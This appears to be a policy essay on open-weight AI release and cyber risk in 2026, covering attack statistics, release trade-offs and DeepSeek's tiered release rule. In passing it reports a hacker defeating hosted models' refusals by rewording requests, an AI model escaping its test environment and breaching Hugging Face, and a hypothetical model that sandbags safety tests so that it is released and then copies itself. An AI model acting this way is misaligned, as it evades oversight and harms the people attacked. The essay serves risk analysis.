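When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on April 7, it wrote that such abilities would soon spread, perhaps to people who wouldn't use them safely, and that the consequences for economies, public safety and national security "could be severe". Two days later the writer Zvi Mowshowitz predicted that the model would give attackers unknown flaws in essentially all software, and that "it would be chaos". On April 10 Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, said it would be "an actual disaster" if criminals or hostile states got hold of the model.

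Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects and has long followed open models, collected these statements in October as examples of language that had seemed exaggerated, so they are not a fair sample of what safety researchers believed. Lambert considered Mowshowitz's statement more reasonable than the others. None of the statements included a date or a number, which makes it hard to judge how accurate they were.

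Other forecasts were more specific. In *Claude Mythos and the Acceleration of Cybersecurity Risk*, Chmura (2026) wrote in late April that attackers would probably exploit more known but unpatched flaws in widely used software over the following months, which would raise the risk of data breaches and large disruptions in critical infrastructure. This forecast is easier to test because researchers already track which published flaws attackers use.

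In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe worried more about privately run open models than about Anthropic's restricted model. In Saxe's account, no single task limits most of the criminal economy, so a model that only finds flaws would change less than one that helps with everything. Someone with a capable private model could supervise teams of hacking agents as they broke into a network and spread through it. Attackers had already done roughly this with Anthropic's hosted models. Anthropic could document those attacks because it hosted the models, but no company can monitor a private copy.

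In early October, a little over a month after Z.ai published the weights, Lambert wrote that GLM-5.3 had reached the feared level of hacking ability and that little seemed to have changed. Lambert thought the world would have been "more or less fine" if Anthropic had accidentally released Mythos with open weights. Lambert expected a clear increase in security incidents, but saw this as an acceleration of existing trends rather than a sudden jump in risk. Lambert thought people who predicted that open models would cripple infrastructure and cause unprecedented harms were probably wrong.

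Later that month, programmers and companies disclosed so many critical flaws, including PHP2Shell and one in the code-hosting service GitLab, that people began to call the month "Black October". In the podcast *Kimi K3.1 Pro, the new cyber reality, and Muse musings* (Lambert, 2026), Lambert and the model evaluator Florian Brand asked whether they had been wrong.

On October 30 Lambert partly revised the claim. Lambert still largely agreed with it but was "nervous about it", and thought "fine" understated the problem for anyone who hadn't expected a turbulent period. Lambert also thought some safety researchers had sensibly described a new era of instability and deserved more credit, and now expected the industry to go through an expensive, forced change in how it handles software. But the chaos had so far mainly affected the operators of large digital products, and finding a flaw was still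 only one step in an attack. For example, someone with a working attack on Firefox still has to get people to visit the web page that contains it.

Lambert's original claim was hard to refute because it allowed for a clear rise in incidents, and Lambert didn't say how large a rise would no longer be fine. Lambert, Wiblin and Mowshowitz were also all writing about a different event, Mythos being in the wrong hands in April, when defenders had barely started to use it. GLM-5.3 came out almost five months later, after participants in Project Glasswing had found thousands of flaws.

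If there is little harm in the autumn, it could therefore mean that an open Mythos would never have been very dangerous, or that the delay gave defenders time to fix the worst flaws. Serious harm would be more informative, because it would have happened despite the delay.

### What attackers did from September to December

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (November 2026). Attackers combined automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to other models. The attacks were faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but the centre did not consider them novel. Good security practice would have prevented nearly all of those it had seen.

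That is good news for organisations that follow such practice, but many don't. The finding supports an argument in Lawfare that governments should put more effort into securing their systems, because people will eventually run models as capable as Mythos 5 on a desktop computer.

Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, or about 52 a day. In the spring, it received fewer than 200 a month, or fewer than seven a day. Many of the October breaches are thought to involve AI, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (November 2026).

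The real increase in attacks could be much smaller than the increase in reports. A single break-in at a company that stores data for hundreds of others can produce hundreds of reports, and organisations that have just read about AI hacking may look harder for intruders. But even if effects like these accounted for three quarters of the October reports, the remaining rate would be nearly twice the spring rate.

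The warning from the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) is the most recent and the most relevant to catastrophic harm. On December 5, the FBI said that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure around the world since at least October, according to Newsweek's *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks...* (December 2026). Attackers who target a power company don't necessarily cut off its customers' electricity. They may fail, steal data and leave, or stay undetected in the network for months, so neither the warning nor the absence of blackouts is much help in predicting what comes next.

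One widely quoted figure, the share of software flaws that attackers exploit, appears more reassuring. By mid-November, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 flaws in 2026, over twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck credits AI with most of the surge, but the share exploited has stayed near 1.4%, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026).

The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploited held steady at 1.4%, but the total grew so much that they exploited about 1,400 of the flaws recorded in 2026, compared with fewer than 700 of those recorded in 2025. If AI had mostly added trivial flaws to the record that no attacker wanted, the share should have fallen by about half. It may still rise, since attackers have had little time to use flaws that became public in October and November.

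Flaws that defenders find with restricted models may be less likely than average to be used by attackers. Of the 442 flaws that VulnCheck traced to Anthropic, it knew of two that attackers had used. At the usual rate, there would have been about six. With numbers this small, the difference could be due to chance.

A count of exploited flaws also leaves out how many victims each one had. Criminals might use one flaw against a single company and another against 10,000. If AI mainly helps them attack more victims through the same flaws, the harm could multiply without changing VulnCheck's percentage.

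### How much of the rise comes from open weights

The timing is consistent with GLM-5.3 having caused the rise, since its weights became public at the end of August and the British centre says the rise began in September. But OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, a restricted model with even stronger hacking ability, on September 3. A before-and-after comparison can't separate the effects of two models released less than a week apart.

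Resold access makes it harder to tell what caused the rise. The British centre says attackers use both resold access and open models, but doesn't say which is more common. If most attackers rely on resold accounts, the rise is mainly a failure of restricted models' safeguards, and withholding GLM-5.3's weights would have prevented little of it. If most rely on downloaded models, open release is the main cause. The public evidence is consistent with either explanation, and the two lead to almost opposite policies.

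Some services are hard to put in either category. Lambert's podcast discusses companies that remove the refusals from open models, host them, and sell access. Customers can then use open weights without downloading anything or buying hardware. An attacker who uses such a service depends on open release, but also leaves records with a company that investigators could question.

Disclosures of software flaws rose along with attacks. Published flaws and repairs give attackers information they can use, and Epoch AI's Firefox experiment showed that GLM-5.3 could turn public repairs into working attacks. Defenders using AI made many of these disclosures, so some of the autumn's harm may be a side effect of defensive work. The same work presumably also prevented an unknown number of attacks.

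Open models may have contributed to this side effect without being its only cause. An attack that exploits a new repair fails unless the repair is public, the attacker has a model or a skilled person to interpret it, and the victims haven't updated. Because every such attack depends on all three conditions, each condition can be correctly blamed for all of the attacks, and the shares attributed to them needn't add up to 100%.

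A release decision should depend on how much harm would happen anyway, but nobody can observe what would have happened in autumn 2026 if Z.ai had kept the weights private. Counting the breaches in which attackers used the model can overstate the harm its release caused. As a hypothetical example, suppose investigators examine 200 breaches and find that the attackers used GLM-5.3 in 40 of them. If 30 of those 40 attackers would have succeeded with GLM-5.2 or a resold account, the release caused only 10 of the breaches, or 5% rather than 20%.

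The count could also be too low. Perhaps another 40 attackers used GLM-5.3 and left no trace of it, and the release may have pushed other developers to publish strong models sooner. On November 4, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which has higher general ability than any earlier open model, so attacks after that date could be due to either release.

### What three months can rule out

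By early December, the events fitted some expectations much better than others.

| Expectation | What should have appeared | What did appear |
|---|---|---|
| Open models with strong hacking ability change very little | Attacks continue at about the spring rate | British and Japanese authorities reported clear increases |
| Attackers use more known but unpatched flaws | More exploited flaws and more breaches | About twice as many exploited flaws as in 2025, and many more breach reports in Japan |
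| Attacks accelerate but defenders cope | More attacks of familiar kinds, most of them preventable | Close to what the British centre described |
| Disaster or chaos | Attacks through unknown flaws in most software, and long failures of essential services | Few signs of novel attacks, but campaigns against critical infrastructure |

Lambert's prediction of an acceleration has been the most accurate so far, and Chmura's more specific forecast also looks accurate. Lambert's early October observation that little had changed does not hold for the autumn as a whole. The immediate collapse suggested by the strongest statements in April did not happen, but this is evidence only about a model released after months of defensive work.

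By December 5, GLM-5.3's weights had been public for 99 days, and no publicly known attack had caused anything like a long failure of power and water across a region. This doesn't rule out a rare catastrophe. If the release had raised the rate of such attacks to an average of one a month, the chance of seeing none in 99 days would have been only about 4%. At one a year, the chance would have been 76%, and at one every ten years, 97%.

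The record is therefore good evidence against monthly catastrophes but very weak evidence against yearly ones, even though one a year would be far more than any government would accept. Even this calculation assumes that attackers could fully use the model from the first day. If they needed two months to build tools around it, only the remaining 39 days count, and the chance of seeing no catastrophe when the average rate is one a month rises from 4% to 28%.

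The release of GLM-5.3 gives someone setting a fixed threshold a modest reason to think that hacking ability becomes catastrophic at a higher level than the strongest April warnings implied. It does little to justify publishing a model as capable as Mythos 5, which was far better than GLM-5.3 at turning flaws into attacks in Z.ai's own tests. The autumn's breaches also did real harm, though most were not catastrophic by the usual definition.

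### Records that would show more

Investigators could learn the most by recording which model an attacker used and how they got access. When investigators seize a server or recover an attacker's tools, they can sometimes tell whether the attacker downloaded the model, used a hosted copy without refusals, or used someone else's account. Companies that sell access also have logs. Private downloads leave the fewest traces, so these records would tend to undercount them, but even a rough breakdown would help distinguish attacks that used an openly released model from attacks in which hosted safeguards failed.

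To estimate what a release added, investigators would also need to work out what the attacker would have done without it. They could have GLM-5.2 and other older open models attempt the same attack in a laboratory. If GLM-5.2 usually succeeds, GLM-5.3 probably made little difference to that attack. If only GLM-5.3 succeeds, the release is much more likely to have mattered, unless the attacker could have bought access to a better model.

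Data on losses would show whether harm has risen along with attacks. Japan's regulator counts a leaked mailing list and the theft of a hospital's records as one report each. If breaches became eight times as common but the average loss fell by three quarters, total losses would double. Insurers already estimate losses when they pay claims, and hospitals and power companies know how long their services were down. Someone would have to combine these figures across countries and publish them, using the same definitions for the periods before and after August 2026.

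The time between a flaw's publication and its first known use in an attack may be the most useful measure of the three for a release rule. Publishing more flaws doesn't by itself shorten this interval, so the surge in disclosure affects it less than it affects a count of attacks. Researchers could compare open-source programs, whose repairs anyone can read, with programs whose code is private. If open models are helping attackers to read repairs, the interval should have shortened most for open-source programs, starting soon after a capable model's weights were released.

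A shorter interval wouldn't prove that open weights were responsible, since attackers can also use restricted models to analyze patches. Later open releases will help separate the two effects because they come at different times from restricted releases. If the interval drops after several open releases in a row and stays level after restricted ones, coincidence is an unlikely explanation. Researchers have to settle their definitions and start collecting data before each release, or they will have to reconstruct the earlier figures from whatever victims happened to report.

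## What withholding a model costs and what it achieves

It is easy to blame a developer for an attack that follows an open release, but the losses from keeping a model private are harder to see because they are mostly things people would have done with it. Supporters of a high threshold for withholding models think these losses are large. They say that defenders and researchers go without a useful tool, and that a few companies and governments control a technology everyone else depends on. They also doubt that withholding a model prevents much harm if another developer is about to publish something similar.

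### What defenders and researchers lose

In July 2026 an autonomous AI agent broke into Hugging Face, the site where many developers publish model weights. To find out what it had done, staff had to analyse a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) explains that they first tried leading hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the work because the log was full of real attack commands. Staff then ran the open-weight GLM-5.2 on the company's own computers and finished in hours what usually takes days. This also kept the attacker's data, and the passwords and keys mentioned in the log, inside the company.

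The Next Web reports that the attacker was an OpenAI model that had escaped from a test environment. An open model therefore helped contain the damage done by a restricted one. NVIDIA's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* uses the incident to argue that defenders need open models at the frontier.

The incident supports a weaker conclusion than that. GLM-5.2 was good enough for this job, even though it was only about as good at hacking as restricted models from four months earlier. Hugging Face says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models, and it advises other companies to have a capable model ready to run in-house before they need it. Providers could also lift their filters for vetted security teams, but the teams would still have to send their data to another company.

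Defenders may need stronger open models as attackers improve. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter that OpenAI, Google and Meta also signed, argues that defenders need models comparable to the ones attackers use. This is a good argument if attackers already have such models through theft or resold accounts, but it is partly circular if attackers would get them by downloading the same open models as defenders, because releasing those models would create some of the need they are meant to meet.

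Withholding a model's weights may hurt researchers more than defenders. Kapoor and colleagues point out that some research on how models work and how to make them safer is impossible without the weights. Once a company retires a hosted model, researchers can't repeat experiments on it, and filters can block legitimate studies, such as simulations of online behavior that include offensive remarks. Even with the weights, researchers can't trace a bias to its source without the training data.

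In the talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, Casper says the benefits of open weights for safety research and for spreading power are hard to overstate. He also mentions about 7,000 models on Hugging Face that people have deliberately stripped of their safeguards. Researchers and attackers need the same freedom to modify a model, so a developer who publishes the weights can't give that freedom to researchers alone.

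### Dependence on a few companies

Nvidia's chief executive argued in an interview for Axios' *Nvidia's Jensen Huang defends Chinese AI amid Kimi panic* (2026) that a world relying on one model would have a single point of attack and source of failure. Kapoor and colleagues compare this to Meltdown and Spectre, two attacks that caused enormous security problems because so many computers used similar processors.

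In June 2026, the US government restricted access to two Anthropic models by nationality. The Next Web reports that Anthropic switched both models off worldwide because it couldn't practically enforce the rule on a shared cloud service. Switching a model off for everyone is impossible once people have downloaded it.

Jie Tang, the founder of Z.ai, values open releases for the same permanence that makes them so risky. In a July letter to staff, which 36Kr's *智谱创始人唐杰发布内部信* (2026) reproduces, Tang wrote that frontier intelligence shouldn't belong only to a few people, and that a few rules shouldn't be able to take it back at any time. Tang thinks real security comes from many people building, sharing and supervising the technology in the open. In the letter, Tang also calls safety the precondition for society to allow such a powerful technology at all.

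Resilience doesn't require every model to be open. A hospital that can switch between hosted models from several companies can cope with losing one. If thousands of organisations instead build on the same downloaded model, they all share any hidden flaw in it, and the developer can't repair their copies. The best protection is probably several independent models, at least one of them under the user's own control. That one can usually be some months behind the most capable models.

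One worry about concentrated power is that a few companies will decide what everyone else may do with AI. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, fears that a handful of private companies will decide in the name of safety who can work at the frontier. Open weights are a good remedy because users can run a model without permission and change how it behaves.

The other danger is that whoever has the best model will use it against everyone else. A government with sole access to a model that can find flaws in every major operating system could have the flaws repaired, or it could use them to spy on its opponents. A long lead gives the model's owner as much time to abuse it as it gives defenders to prepare. The argument for a head start therefore assumes that whoever is ahead will behave well. If they don't, a very wide gap between restricted and unrestricted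 models is itself a risk.

A fixed threshold would widen this gap every year. The best restricted models have been improving by about 14 points a year on Epoch AI's general index. If open models stopped improving and restricted ones kept up that pace, the gap would grow from 8 points, its average in early 2026, to 50 in three years. A threshold that covers only dangerous abilities would do less damage if developers can keep those abilities out of a model that is otherwise improving. That looks more feasible for virology than for hacking.

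Publishing more models would not remove the second danger either, because the leaders would still have newer models, some of them unreleased, and far more computing power. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, similarly argues that the most dangerous model may be one that an authoritarian government trains in secret for its army and security services. That danger would be the same whether or not other developers published their weights. Open weights protect people better against being cut off than against a more powerful opponent. To be protected against such an opponent, people also need laws and outside inspections that apply to the leaders.

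### Testing open and closed models alike

Amodei set out this view in a statement for Anthropic on July 27, three days after the open letter. Amodei opposes a ban on open weights and calls open models without dangerous capabilities a public good, but thinks open weights may carry more risk than closed ones. Amodei also disagrees with the letter about defence, arguing that wide access to a capability could help attackers more than defenders, especially in biology, where defences take years.

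Amodei wants all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, to be required to undergo testing before release for hacking risks, biological risks and alignment (whether a model reliably does what people intend). Less capable models, such as those from universities and start-ups, would be exempt. The tests would have to be global to work. He thinks China might agree to limited cooperation, because preventing biological weapons is in its interest too.

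If a model did badly in a mandatory test, a company hosting it could add safeguards, but an open-weight developer would usually have to keep the weights private. Mandatory testing would therefore limit how capable openly released models could be, even though Amodei opposes a ban on open models as a category. The statement doesn't specify that limit. Tests before release also can't show whether attackers or defenders will gain more, because that depends on what both groups do afterwards.

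Each of these people has money at stake. Huang expects free models to increase demand for chips, Tang's company became known worldwide by giving its models away, and Amodei's company sells restricted models. *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (Artzi, 2026) calls the whole discussion extremely opportunistic. But as The Next Web's *Zhipu's founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone* says of Tang, an argument isn't wrong just because the person making it would benefit from it.

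### Greenblatt's argument for tolerating the deaths

Most defenders of open release don't believe it would kill many people. The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks it would, but still advises people worried about AI takeover not to campaign against open release. *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (Greenblatt, 2025), written shortly after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra safeguards, is about what would happen if open models could significantly help amateurs make biological weapons.

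Greenblatt's very uncertain estimate is 100,000 more expected deaths a year than in a world where only hosted models have the ability and their safeguards are good. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like Covid-19, which Greenblatt says killed about 30 million people. He puts the added chance at somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points a year. Exactly 0.1 points would mean 30,000 expected deaths, so reaching 100,000 requires either an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much worse than Covid-19. Righetti's central estimate is 12,000 added deaths a year, about an eighth of Greenblatt's.

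If each life is worth $1 million to $10 million, the damage comes to between $100 billion and $1 trillion a year. To offset this, publishing the weights would have to raise economic output by 0.1% to 1% more than offering the same models only as a service. Greenblatt doubts that it would, and would consider these releases harmful on balance if nothing else mattered.

But Greenblatt also thinks there is roughly a 30% chance that AI systems will take over from humans, and puts expected deaths from takeover and other sources at perhaps 20% of humanity. Open weights could reduce that risk by letting researchers outside the companies retrain models freely, study them without refusals and examine their internal workings. They also make the public more aware of what AI can do, which might help prevent a small group from using it to seize power. But outsiders could also use the weights to make AI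 generally more capable, which Greenblatt thinks is probably bad. Greenblatt still thinks the reduction in larger risks probably outweighs the deaths from releasing the weights.

The post doesn't estimate how much open weights would reduce the risk, but a very small reduction would be enough to offset the deaths they caused. A fifth of 8 billion people is 1.6 billion expected deaths. If open models at this level caused 100,000 deaths a year for five years, they would only have to lower the larger toll by one part in 3,200 to offset those deaths. Someone who expects AI to kill 0.1% of humanity, or 8 million people, would need a reduction of about 6%. So the argument will mainly persuade people who already expect a disaster. Even for them it is fragile, because nobody can measure an effect as small as one part in 3,200, and if open weights *raised* the risk by that much, the total harm from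 releasing them would double.

Greenblatt wouldn't campaign for these releases, because they would mean "paying a large tax in blood" for an uncertain benefit. Greenblatt thinks a company would be acting unilaterally and aggressively if it published a model with a reasonable chance of being above this level, unless an impartial and legitimate body had made the decision. But Greenblatt also advises people who worry mainly about takeover not to campaign against such releases, since the releases probably help them and a fight with supporters of open models would hurt them politically.

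Greenblatt would rather see companies pressed to test their models properly, keep their existing promises, remove virology data from training and support better screening of DNA orders. Removing the data might cut the risk to a half or a third of what it would otherwise be. Much better screening could eliminate most of the risk at this level of capability.

Greenblatt expects open release to become harmful at higher levels of capability, such as when models speed up progress in AI algorithms by about half, or when they can copy themselves and keep running without human help. Greenblatt is less certain about a third threshold, when models significantly speed up research into new biological weapons. The argument therefore also implies a limit on how capable openly released models should be, though a higher one than the biological estimate alone would suggest.

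Readers challenged several steps in the discussion below Greenblatt's post:

- **The research benefit may be small.** One reader had found little sign of safety researchers using the full versions of DeepSeek's R1 and V3. They mostly used much smaller models, with 8 billion or 32 billion parameters. Greenblatt agreed that the benefit was quite uncertain, but said that people also used models with 70 billion parameters and would move to larger ones.
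- **Few terrorists try to kill as many people as possible.** They could already do much more damage by simpler means, and they don't. Greenblatt replied that a few slightly competent attempts would be enough for such low probabilities, and that one widely reported attack could inspire others.
- **The estimate may be too low.** One reader thought that open models would raise the chance of a pandemic by more than 0.1 points a year.
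- **A dangerous model could hide its abilities.** It might deliberately do badly in a company's tests, so that the company published it, and then spread copies of itself. Open release would then increase the risk of takeover.

The first reply weakens the case for accepting the deaths the most, because that case depends entirely on the benefits. If small models are enough for most safety research, developers can publish those and withhold the largest. Greenblatt also acknowledges that the benefits would be substantially lower if companies gave outside researchers better access to their models. Better access seems worth trying before anyone accepts 100,000 expected deaths a year. Konwinski similarly prefers a well-funded research commons to "openness at all costs".

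In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, Scott Alexander also declines to oppose open release, but for a different reason. He thinks governments hate preparing for disasters and then react strongly to the first small one. He expects that expensive hacks or a clumsy anthrax attack would lead to a ban long before a catastrophe, so he thinks campaigners should save their influence for other causes.

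A ban can't remove models that people have already downloaded, so this plan to wait for a small disaster is safe only if the models published by then can't cause a large one. Alexander acknowledges that, because biological attacks are so rare, AI might go from slightly helpful to extremely helpful before anyone tries one.

### If another developer is about to publish

A single developer usually can't choose between a world with a dangerous open model and a world without one. In the invented example used earlier, publishing a model adds 90,000 expected deaths a year. If another developer publishes an equally capable model three months later, withholding the first model prevents only the deaths in those three months:

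90,000 × 3/12 = 22,500

That is one-twentieth of the 450,000 deaths that the release would otherwise seem to cause over five years. Each further month of delay averts another 7,500. Developers can sometimes estimate the delay from what their rivals announce. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reports that by late June, Tang had said Z.ai would probably have an open model rivalling Anthropic's Fable before the end of the year. A company deciding then whether to publish a model of Fable's ability could have expected withholding it to gain about six months at most, which would avert up to 45,000 deaths at the invented rate.

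If a rival will release an equivalent model in three months, withholding deprives legitimate users of only three months of benefits. If a year of those benefits isn't worth 90,000 lives, then three months of them probably aren't worth 22,500. The prospect of a rival release reduces both the harm prevented and the benefits lost without changing which is larger. The developer's own losses may last longer than the delay, since customers who adopt a rival's model may never come back. This may be why developers are too easily convinced by the common argument that a rival's release makes withholding pointless.

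The delay also depends on how other developers respond.

| What other developers do if the first one withholds | Time until an equal open model | Expected deaths averted |
|---|---|---|
| They carry on as planned | 3 months | 22,500 |
| They hurry to fill the gap | 1 month | 7,500 |
| They hold back for six more months | 9 months | 67,500 |
| They are equally likely to hurry or hold back | 5 months on average | 37,500 |

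A rival that planned to publish in three months can bring its release forward by at most three months, but can postpone it for much longer. If nobody knows how rivals will react, this asymmetry is a mild reason to withhold a model.

Withholding can still do more harm than good. Suppose the first developer's model would add only 45,000 deaths a year because its training data was filtered. Suppose also that nobody would publish an unfiltered version if people could already download this one. If the developer withholds the model and a rival publishes an unfiltered equivalent three months later, there would be 67,500 additional deaths in the first year instead of 45,000.

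There is little evidence about how developers react. Dataconomy reports that Tang called the release of GLM-5.2 partly a response to recent restrictions on American AI services. So restrictions in one country may have encouraged an open release in another, although Z.ai regularly publishes its weights and might well have released GLM-5.2 anyway. But Z.ai also held back GLM-5.3 for two weeks, a short delay that would avert about 3,500 deaths at the invented rate.

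Open releases also make it harder to defend limits on other models. In July, White House adviser David Sacks said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic had opposed the government's June order, arguing that the same capability was widely available in other models.

A developer should count such effects when it estimates what publishing would do. If its release would lead a competitor to publish a stronger model two months sooner, and that model would cause another 60,000 deaths a year, withholding would avert 10,000 deaths on top of the original 22,500.

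### Are limits on access already moot?

In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) calls the attempt to keep dangerous models away from bad actors "an unwinnable battle". Uren, who writes a cybersecurity newsletter, argued in June that open models had become extremely useful to expert hackers and that safeguards on hosted models weren't stopping less skilled ones.

In Uren's main example, a hacker used Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 in attacks on at least 14 companies. The hacker gave vague instructions and told the models that the work was authorised. In more than 1,000 sessions, GPT-5.2 flagged one breach of its usage policy and Opus 4.5 flagged nine, and the hacker got past the objections each time by using gentler wording. Uren attributes this more to the task than to the safeguards, since criminal hacking and authorised testing look alike. Uren thought that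 by June the same hacker could have used an open model on a private computer.

Huang also thinks the limits achieve little, and told Axios in July that Anthropic should offer Mythos to everyone because open models were available anyway. But Huang wanted Anthropic to provide it as a service and harden it through testing and quick repairs. That is a much smaller step than publishing the weights, because Anthropic could still monitor users and ban them.

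Both were early. No open model available in June or July could match Mythos Preview, and Uren acknowledged that attackers couldn't simply ask an open model to run a whole campaign by itself. Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights about two months after Uren wrote, which gave defenders more time. The hacker's success doesn't show that the limits on Mythos had failed either, because Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, unlike Mythos Preview, were available to ordinary customers. Uren's example is better evidence against relying on refusals than against restricting access.

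Elsewhere in the same newsletter, Uren discusses police operations that have repeatedly shut down services criminals use to spread malicious software. Many of the services came back within three to six months, but Uren still thinks the operations are worthwhile because criminals have to spend time and effort rebuilding their tools. A delay of similar length in access to a dangerous model could be worthwhile for the same reason. It would also give people time to learn about the model's risks, which AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* acknowledges may be unfamiliar at the frontier.

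Even if one release has made limits on that capability pointless, the next model may be more dangerous. Suppose people can already download a model that adds 90,000 expected deaths a year, and a new one would raise the total to 200,000. Delaying the new model by three months would avert a quarter of the additional 110,000, or 27,500 expected deaths.

If developers delay every new model, they save lives every year. Suppose yearly deaths from open models would otherwise grow by 90,000 each year. If developers always publish three months later than they could, there are 22,500 fewer deaths each year. The delay saves fewer lives if better defences slow that growth, and Uren is right that governments should pay for those defences whatever developers decide to publish.

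## Writing the release rule and applying it

In December 2025 DeepSeek released V3.2, a model only slightly behind the best American ones. According to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, the company didn't appear to have tested the model's safety first. On December 3, 2026, DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of a policy under which it could refuse to release its own weights. The policy is a useful example of a release rule because it compares each model with both open-weight and restricted ones, and also sets limits that don't refer to other models. The text may not be final. According to *DeepSeek首次写明什么情况不开源* (2026), a report by the Chinese news site Guancha, the file had disappeared from DeepSeek's website by December 4, though other people had saved copies.

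### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek offers models through its own service and as downloadable weights. It now approves the two separately, so it may host a model that it considers too dangerous to publish. Before publishing a model, staff compare it with the strongest downloadable models and the leading restricted models, separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They don't consider the overall ranking because, according to ChinaTechNews, a model that is behind on average could still lead in one dangerous area.

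| Tier | Ability in the domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the standard safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the restricted frontier | Complete a red-line analysis, apply protective measures, consider a staged release and get the ethics committee's approval |
| L3 | At least equal to the restricted frontier | Show in a red-line analysis that a documented safety margin remains, and get the committee's approval |

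刘 reports that staff test every candidate for open release without the service's safeguards, even at L1. At L2, they must also prioritize protections that still work after someone downloads the model, but they only have to consider a staged release.

A red line marks a level of risk that DeepSeek treats as unacceptable. The company bases its red lines on the Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0, by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. DeepSeek has five red lines across the four domains and defines them by the setting in which the model runs, the source of the threat and the ability that makes the harm possible. The safety margin is the distance between the red line and the residual risk, the risk that remains after all protective measures.

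DeepSeek staff estimate that risk by recording how severe and how likely each harm is, how uncertain they are and why, and what the release adds both at the margin and cumulatively, according to *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026), a report in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidx. The cumulative figure could reveal risk that builds up unnoticed when staff compare each model only with the last one. *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策 明确高风险模型开源红线* (魏, 2026) reports that if the remaining risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can pause the release, publish a different version or remove the dangerous ability.

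The ethics committee has at least seven members, drawn from the management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy*. It can invite outside experts but doesn't have to. DeepSeek also keeps the teams that test models organisationally independent of the teams that release them. That should help, but the committee makes the final decision, and it includes managers and product staff, who have reasons to want a release.

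Outsiders can't check how wide a margin DeepSeek requires, because the company relies on expert judgement instead of numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full margin analyses. Each model card, the document that describes a released model, will name the risks assessed, summarise the test results and give the reasons for the release. Readers will learn that DeepSeek found a margin, but perhaps not how wide it was or what would have been too narrow. ChinaTechNews adds that organisations subject to European law may still have to test the downloaded weights themselves before using them in high-risk work.

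Some of this vagueness is hard to avoid. A precise limit for manipulation would be mostly guesswork now, and a company that has to publish a number may choose one it knows it can meet. But DeepSeek could publish the reasoning behind a margin without helping attackers. 刘 also doubts that companies will keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests, and without the analyses it will be hard to tell whether DeepSeek has kept its own.

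### A worked example

The scores in this example are invented. Suppose that in every domain the strongest open-weight model scores 60 and the best restricted model scores 80, and that DeepSeek wants to publish a model with the scores below.

| Domain | Candidate's score | Tier | What DeepSeek must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | 66 | L2 | Analyse the red lines, add protections that survive a download and get approval |
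| Chemical and biological risks | 55 | L1 | Complete the standard assessment |
| Harmful manipulation | 81 | L3 | Prove a documented margin below the red line and get approval |
| Loss of control | 58 | L1 | Complete the standard assessment |

All four scores belong to the same set of weights, and DeepSeek can't release some of the model's abilities while withholding others, so the strictest tier applies to the whole model. If the model is weak at biology but staff can't show a margin for manipulation, they either retrain it or keep it on the hosted service, assuming it has passed the separate assessment for hosting.

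If retraining lowers the manipulation score from 81 to 79, the model falls to L2, where DeepSeek no longer has to document a margin. Two points are probably within the test's error, so the model may be as manipulative as before. A developer under pressure to publish might be able to exploit this loophole without retraining, by running the test again.

A rule can prevent this by assigning the higher tier whenever the evidence is unclear. Suppose each score could be off by five points in either direction, and staff classify the model by the top of that range. Biology becomes 60 and loss of control 63, which moves both from L1 to L2. Cyberattacks stay in L2 at 71, and manipulation stays in L3. For the model to leave L3, retraining would then have to bring its manipulation score below 75. This rule creates more work on models that turn out to be harmless, but that seems acceptable because nobody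 can reverse a release.

### When the reference model improves

Now suppose another developer publishes a model that scores 70 on cyberattacks. DeepSeek's candidate still scores 66, but it is weaker than the strongest open-weight model, so it drops from L2 to L1 in that domain. DeepSeek could publish the candidate after a standard assessment if the candidate had no problem with manipulation.

Now that an attacker could download a better model, withholding the candidate would prevent less harm. That can be a good reason to publish it, but the candidate itself is no safer, since someone who used it to attack a hospital would be as likely to succeed as before.

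With a fixed red line, by contrast, the other developer's release doesn't change the result. If the line for cyberattacks is at 65, the candidate is above it and fails both before and after that release. If the line is at 75 and DeepSeek requires a five-point margin, the candidate passes both times.

DeepSeek's policy has red lines, but it requires red-line analysis only from L2 upwards. If another developer has already released a model above a red line, DeepSeek's candidate could drop to L1 and skip that analysis. DeepSeek could then publish a model that is also above the line, unless the standard assessment happens to catch the problem. The simplest fix is to require the analysis in every tier. DeepSeek could still decide that a dangerous public model makes its own release harmless by comparison, but the committee would have to argue for this openly instead of getting the result automatically.

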